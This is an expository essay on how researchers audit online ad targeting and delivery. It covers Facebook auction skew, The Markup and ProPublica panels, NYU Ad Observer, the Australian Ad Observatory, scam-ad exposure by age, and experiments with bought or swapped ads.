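*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes how advertising usually works on the web. An advertiser registers an ad and describes an audience, such as "busy people looking for a convenient meal". When someone opens a page with space for an ad, the website sends an ad network some data about the page and an identifier for the visitor. The network uses a targeting model and an instant auction to choose the ad. If the visitor later buys something, the network credits the sale to an ad it believes was responsible. Facebook and TikTok do all this within their own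 apps.

The highest bidder doesn't always win. In simplified form, Facebook ranks the competing ads by:

Value of showing the ad = advertiser's bid per click × predicted chance that this person clicks

Facebook also takes the ad's quality into account. Suppose a bus company will pay $2 a click for a driver recruitment ad and a clothes shop will pay $1 a click for its ad. Both target all adults.

| Viewer | Job ad | Shop ad | Ad shown |
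|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | $2 × 0.5% = 1.0 cent | $1 × 1.5% = 1.5 cents | Shop |
| Man | $2 × 1% = 2.0 cents | $1 × 0.5% = 0.5 cents | Job |

Women in this example are half as likely as men to click on the job ad, yet none of them see it. Real auctions have many more bidders and less uniform predictions, so the result is rarely this extreme.

Competition among advertisers can also skew an ad's audience when the platform's predictions don't favour any group. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) cites an experiment in which ads for science and engineering education reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click. A likely reason is that other advertisers pay more to reach women.

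| Step | How the audience can become skewed | What contributors' records show |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The advertiser includes or excludes a group | Often the criteria, if the platform explains them |
| Use of the platform | Some groups are online more, or at other times | When the contributor saw each ad |
| Auction | Rivals bid more for some groups | The winning ad, but no bids or losing ads |
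| Prediction | The platform expects some groups to respond more | The winning ad, but no predictions |

Facebook explains how an ad was targeted when a user clicks "Why am I seeing this ad?". These explanations are useful but imperfect. For example, one may show that the advertiser uploaded a list of customers, but not who else is on the list.

### Credit ads that excluded people by age

Citizen Browser, The Markup's paid panel, collected these explanations along with the ads. *Credit Card Ads Were Targeted by Age, Violating Facebook's Anti-Discrimination Policy* (2021) identified 91 ads for financial products from four companies that restricted the audience by age. Aspiration excluded everyone under 25 from an ad for its credit card. The Markup counted versions of an ad separately, so there were fewer than 91 distinct campaigns.

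Facebook's policy banned age targeting for credit ads. The company had agreed to such a ban in a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, and one of its vice presidents had described the policy to a Senate subcommittee two days before The Markup published. A day after publication, Facebook replied that it was removing the ads and that "machines and human reviewers make mistakes", according to The Markup's *Facebook Pledges to Remove Discriminatory Credit and Loan Ads* (2021), but it didn't explain how the ads had got through. The Markup's *Senator Calls Facebook Response on Discriminatory Ads Inadequate* (2021) reports that Senator Mazie Hirono demanded a fuller account and then called Facebook's answer "evasive and inadequate". One of the companies, Hometap, said it hadn't known its agency was still using age ranges, and changed its ads.

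The panel had about 1,800 members, but data from one member would have shown that Aspiration excluded people under 25, because Facebook's explanation of the ad included the age limit.

For *Who Sees More Ads on Facebook*, The Markup had no explanations for the ads it collected. Its panel of more than 2,500 people sent in the top 10 to 20 posts of their feeds several times a day. Each capture contained an average of almost 2.4 ads in Georgia and about 1.9 in Iowa, and 2.19 for women and 2.08 for men. Facebook objected that the panel was too small to reflect advertising on the platform. The objection is fair for the states, since The Markup included any group that made up at least 1 percent of the panel, or about 25 people. But a larger panel wouldn't have shown whether targeting or delivery caused the differences, as The Markup acknowledged.

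### Political ads that Facebook didn't label

Facebook requires political advertisers to declare their ads and keeps declared ads in a public library for seven years. When Facebook catches an undeclared ad that is already running, it stops the ad and adds it to the library without a sponsor's name. Undeclared ads that Facebook never catches don't appear in the library, so auditors have to find them elsewhere.

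ProPublica's extension for collecting political ads dates from autumn 2017, before the library existed. According to ProPublica's *How We Are Monitoring Political Ads on Facebook*, an algorithm estimated which ads in a volunteer's feed were political. More than 16,000 people eventually took part. The volunteers were anonymous, so ProPublica couldn't tell whether it received fewer Republican ads because most volunteers were liberals or because Democrats advertised more.

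For the 2018 midterm elections, the polling firm YouGov paid a second group to use a version of the extension that linked each ad to the viewer's age, political views and other traits. From 15 October to election day, 3,588 of them submitted at least five ads each. Over 70 percent of the political ads reached at least twice as many people on one side of politics as on the other.

ProPublica called these ads "highly targeted by ideology", but Facebook's ad delivery could have produced the same pattern, and chance could have contributed. An ad seen by only three panel members would always count as lopsided, because the most even split possible is two to one. ProPublica's account doesn't mention a minimum number of viewers.

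The collection also contained political ads that Facebook had failed to label, including some from Senator Kamala Harris and Uber. According to Applebaum's *Regulate social media for democracy's sake*, Facebook accepted ProPublica's corrections for about a year, then quietly disabled the tool.

New York University's Ad Observer continued this work until Facebook acted against its researchers. By October 2020 it had more than 6,500 volunteers, and the team had begun publishing a list of missing ads. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Promised To Label Political Ads* (2020) describes 11 ads for Joe Biden that didn't disclose who had paid for them. They ran on the page of Mitú, a media company for young Latinos. Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said they were paid partnerships, which resemble an influencer's sponsored posts and which Facebook's ad library didn't make transparent.

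Edelson and her colleagues had earlier found that 9.7 percent of political ads from May 2018 to June 2019, worth $37 million, ran without a disclosure. As of October 2020, the figure for that year was 8.6 percent. These rates probably understate the problem, because the library omits ads that Facebook never recognised as political.

Ads could also disappear from the library because Facebook applied changes in its advertising rules to old ads. After the NYU team reported the gaps, Facebook restored about 46,000 ads worth at least $7.37 million, according to NYU Tandon's *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook*.

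Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues later audited Facebook's enforcement on a much larger scale, without data from contributors. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* analysed 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers. For every 100 undeclared ads that Facebook identified as political, it missed about 161. In the United States, 55 percent of the ads it identified weren't political. The researchers counted missed ads only from advertisers they could recognise as political, such as parties and candidates, so the true number missed was probably higher. Both Facebook and this kind of audit could miss an undeclared ad from a company like Mitú, but a contributor's extension might still record it.

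### Using contributed ads to test the library

Suppose contributors see 400 different political ads during a campaign, and the auditor finds 340 of them in the library. The library then covers 85 percent (340 / 400) of the political ads the contributors saw.

The auditor has to decide which ads are political without relying on Facebook's label, or the test will leave out the unlabelled ones. Matching ads by identification number is best because many share the same text. The auditor should also search again a few weeks later, in case Facebook added some ads late.

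The missing ads may have a common cause. If 40 of the 60 missing ads came from one page that used paid partnerships, the library included 340 of the other 360 ads, or 94 percent. Facebook could then fix most of the problem by including paid partnerships in the library.

Coverage of ads that nobody in the study saw is much harder to estimate. If the library lists 1,700 political ads from the campaign and contributors saw 340 of them, they saw 20 percent of the listed ads.

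| Contributors' chance of seeing a missing ad | Missing ads implied by the 60 they saw | Library's coverage of all political ads |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the same as for listed ads | 300 | 1,700 of 2,000, or 85% |
| 10% | 600 | 1,700 of 2,300, or 74% |

The contributed ads can't show which row is right. The second row is plausible because Facebook appears to check ads more closely once they reach many people, so the ads it misses may tend to have small audiences.

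Even a large panel is likely to miss ads that few people see. In ProPublica's YouGov panel of 3,588 people, the most widely seen ad, which called for Donald Trump's impeachment, reached only 146. If an ad reaches one adult in 10,000, a random panel of that size has about a 30 percent chance of including anyone who saw it (1 − 0.9999³⁵⁸⁸). ProPublica thought this might explain why it never found ads from the foreign influence campaigns that were then in the news.

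### The Australian Ad Observatory

Australian researchers adapted the method to ads of every kind. Angus, Obeid and colleagues (2024) report in *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* that 1,945 people had joined the project by December 2022. In a year, participants' browser extensions recorded 728,925 views of 279,450 different ads.

About a third of the participants donated nothing because Facebook gave them a version of its page that the extension couldn't read. Facebook also disguises the word "Sponsored" to defeat ad blockers. Changes to this disguise caused a sharp drop in the data around July 2022 and gaps in September and October. A chart of gambling ads by month would therefore show a fall at those times even if Facebook displayed as many as before.

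On average, a user saw ads from the same advertiser six times. The researchers had grouped ads by the page that ran them, but the report describes the figure as the number of times a user saw the same ad. That can't be right, since all the participants together saw each ad only 2.6 times on average.

The observatory made its best-known discovery during the 2022 federal election, when its logo-recognition software flagged an ad that displayed the logos of three parties and lacked the required disclosure. Reporters at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) linked the ad to a candidate for the right-wing One Nation party. The party dropped the candidate, and the electoral commission investigated.

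The researchers later built a phone version called the Mobile Online Advertising Toolkit (MOAT). It keeps only the ads and leaves out friends' posts, so it protects privacy much better than an ordinary screen recording. According to ADM+S's *The Australian Mobile Ad Toolkit Privacy Policy*, it also discards recordings of apps that aren't part of the study.

Before the 2025 federal election, the team paid just over 100 people to install MOAT. ADM+S's *Hidden ads and misleading claims flood election feeds* (2026) reports that MOAT collected more than 22,000 ads from platforms including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Five days before the vote, *What political ads are Australians seeing online?* (Angus, Parker and colleagues, 2025) put the share of political ads at under 2 percent. A later talk, which Bruns (2025) summarises in *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising*, gave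 5 percent for Facebook, 2 percent for Instagram and almost none for TikTok. Most political ads appeared in the last days of the campaign, which may explain the higher figures. Even at 3 percent, 22,000 ads would include only about 660 political ones, too few to compare one electorate with another.

Participants saw about as many ads from other groups as from registered parties. Some of these groups had names that suggested a grassroots movement, such as Mums for Nuclear. Another, Australians for Natural Gas, was working with a polling firm used by the conservative Coalition, according to an ABC investigation. Many of these ads met the formal disclosure rules by naming an intermediary, so they would pass a library coverage test even though voters couldn't tell who was behind them. The researchers recommended real-time disclosure of these groups' funding and donors, and a national law against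 misleading political ads. The Point's *Perfectly legal to lie* (2026) notes that South Australia has had such a law for forty years.

### Alcohol and gambling ads

An earlier pilot of the mobile toolkit involved people who had been harmed by alcohol or gambling or were at risk of harm. Participants also gave the researchers the interests that Facebook had assigned to them and a list of advertisers that had targeted them. ADM+S's *Research reveals Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians* (2024) reports that Facebook had assigned interests in these products to people who were trying to cut down, and that companies had uploaded data about them for targeting.

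This is good evidence that the companies' marketing reached people who wanted to avoid it, but not that the companies targeted them because they were vulnerable. Someone who used to bet every week would be on a bookmaker's customer list whether or not they were now trying to stop. To test whether at-risk people get more of these ads, the researchers would need the same records from customers who aren't trying to cut down.

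VicHealth (2021), a health promotion agency in the state of Victoria, used a simpler method and asked young people to send in examples. Of the 54 participants aged 16 or 17, 67 percent saw alcohol ads and 22 percent saw gambling ads. These are percentages of people, so they don't show how much of anyone's feed was such ads. A Deakin University project can measure that from young people's screen recordings. The project has expanded to 300 participants, according to the university's *Alarming exposure to food, alcohol and tobacco marketing from a young age* (2025).

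### Who sees scams and clickbait

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how unwanted ads are distributed. The researchers paid Americans to use a modified version of Ad Observer for three months each between November 2021 and September 2022. Of the 184 people who enrolled, 132 contributed at least 30 ads. Trained readers classified 32,587 ads by hand, checking the advertiser's website and reviews when they suspected a scam.

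Participants disliked about half of the ads classified as deceptive, clickbait or potentially prohibited, and 44 percent of those on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. They disliked 29 percent of neutral ads. The researchers therefore grouped the more disliked categories as "problematic". Problematic ads made up an average of 12 percent of the ads a person saw.

The share of problematic ads was 5.1 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people, after accounting for gender, race and education (95% interval 2 to 8). It was 6.4 points lower for women, mostly because they saw fewer financial ads. This difference is not clearly an advantage, because the financial category included savings accounts as well as high-interest loans.

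Advertisers caused some of the age gap. Facebook's explanations showed that advertisers behind deceptive and clickbait ads included older age groups in their targeting more often than neutral advertisers did. To isolate Facebook's contribution, Ali and colleagues looked at the one-fifth of ads that used the default audience of all American adults, where advertisers' targeting couldn't explain a gap. Among these, the share of problematic ads was still 7.7 percentage points higher for older people (95% interval 2 to 13).

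Ali and colleagues attribute older people's greater exposure to scam ads purely to Facebook's "optimization". Their data support the broader explanation that something in delivery steered these ads towards older people. Facebook might have predicted that older people would click on them more, but reputable advertisers might also have outbid scammers for younger people. The researchers had no data on bids or budgets, so they couldn't distinguish these possibilities.

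Another finding is much less certain. Among ads with default targeting, the share of deceptive ads was 2.8 percentage points higher for Hispanic participants. But only 16 participants were Hispanic, and the difference across all their ads was small and not statistically significant. The researchers also tested 36 such differences in that part of the analysis, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

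### Counting ads or counting people

In the same study, 36 of the 132 participants received 80 percent of the deceptive ads. Some concentration is normal because some people use Facebook more, but the neutral ads were less concentrated, with 60 participants receiving 80 percent of them.

Concentration like this can make a whole group look more exposed than most of its members are. Suppose a group of 42 older contributors and a group of 40 younger contributors each send in 10,000 ads. Scams make up 5 percent of the older group's ads and 2 percent of the younger group's.

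| Contributors | Ads per person | Scams per person | Scam share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 older people | 2,000 | 190 | 9.5% |
| 40 other older people | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| 40 younger people | 250 | 5 | 2% |

Two people saw 380 of the older group's 500 scam ads. If each person is weighted equally, the older group's average is (2 × 9.5% + 40 × 2%) / 42, or about 2.4 percent. The gap between the groups falls from 3 percentage points to 0.4, and in both groups scams make up 2 percent of the ads seen by the median person.

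Both ways of counting are correct. Counting ads shows where the scam ads went, which helps estimate how many chances scammers had to cheat older people. Counting people is better for judging whether a typical older person's feed is worse. In this example it isn't, and a headline that older users see two and a half times as many scams would mislead most of them. But discarding the two heavy users as outliers would also be wrong, since they may be the people most at risk. An auditor should report both figures and investigate what those two users have in common.

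Ali and colleagues calculated each participant's problematic share before comparing groups, so heavy Facebook users didn't dominate their 5.1-point result. A few people with unusually high shares could still have raised the average. Weighting participants equally also gives more weight to noisy records, since a single scam among 30 ads produces a share of 3.3 percent. A sensible minimum number of ads per person, such as the researchers' 30, limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

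### Buying ads to isolate delivery

An auditor can measure delivery more directly by becoming an advertiser. The auditor buys several ads at the same time with the same budget and target audience, changes only the text or picture, and uses the platform's reports to see who received each one. Targeting then can't explain any difference in who saw them. Upturn, an American think tank, ran an ad for a bus driver job, and Facebook showed it to four times as many men as women, according to ProPublica.

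*Discrimination through optimization* used this method on a larger scale. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female, even though the researchers had requested the same audience for both.

A skew in who sees a job ad could reflect differences in people's qualifications. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controlled for this by comparing ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces had different proportions of men and women, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook's delivery of the ads was skewed in line with the existing workforces, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. The experiments cost nearly $5,000 and took several months.

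Buying ads and measuring who receives them isolates delivery far better than contributed data can, but only for ads that the auditor is willing to buy. No university would run an ad for a real investment scam, for example. Bought ads also can't show what else was in a person's feed, or whether the same few people receive most of the harmful ads.

Audits that involved buying ads also contributed to a change in how Facebook delivers ads. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the audience eligible for a housing ad with the people who see it and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. It later extended the system to job and credit ads. The system doesn't cover clickbait or scams, so it wouldn't correct the age gap that Ali and colleagues found.

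On TikTok, auditors have controlled the accounts and phones that receive ads instead of the ads themselves. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) examined whether the ads depend on how an account interacts with videos and on the price of the phone, using 12,608 ads in one study and 11,647 in another. It also cites an earlier test in which the ads shown to two accounts with a stated age of 18 were more alike than those shown to accounts with a stated age of 13. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, another 2026 audit of TikTok, warns that many algorithm audits are hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time.

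### Changing the ads people see

Contributors can also take part in experiments on their own ads. In 2023, researchers used a browser extension called Intervenr to test how much people benefit from personalised advertising. They paired participants at random and, after a period of normal browsing, replaced each person's ads with their partner's for a week. Of the 402 people who joined, 244 completed both phases.

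On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, participants rated their interest in their own ads at 3.89 and in the swapped ads at 2.74. Personalisation made the ads more relevant, but only to about neutral. By the end of the week, participants' interest in the kind of ads their partner received had risen by 17 percent, while interest in their own had barely changed, so some of the apparent advantage of personalised ads may come from familiarity.

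The swap replaced the results of both targeting and delivery, so the experiment can't show which made the ads more relevant. The swap also affected only a small part of what participants paid attention to. They viewed only about a fifth of the ads the extension recorded, and clicked on 123 of more than 300,000.

*Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) tested Facebook's "See less" ad control. Participants shared their ads in three rounds about a week apart, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to choose "See less" for ads about parenting or weight control. People who hadn't been getting such ads first visited relevant advertisers' websites so that there would be ads to reduce. "See less" didn't significantly reduce the number of ads on either topic. Only 46 people used it for parenting and 28 for weight control, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably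 have detected an effect if "See less" reliably removed most of these ads.
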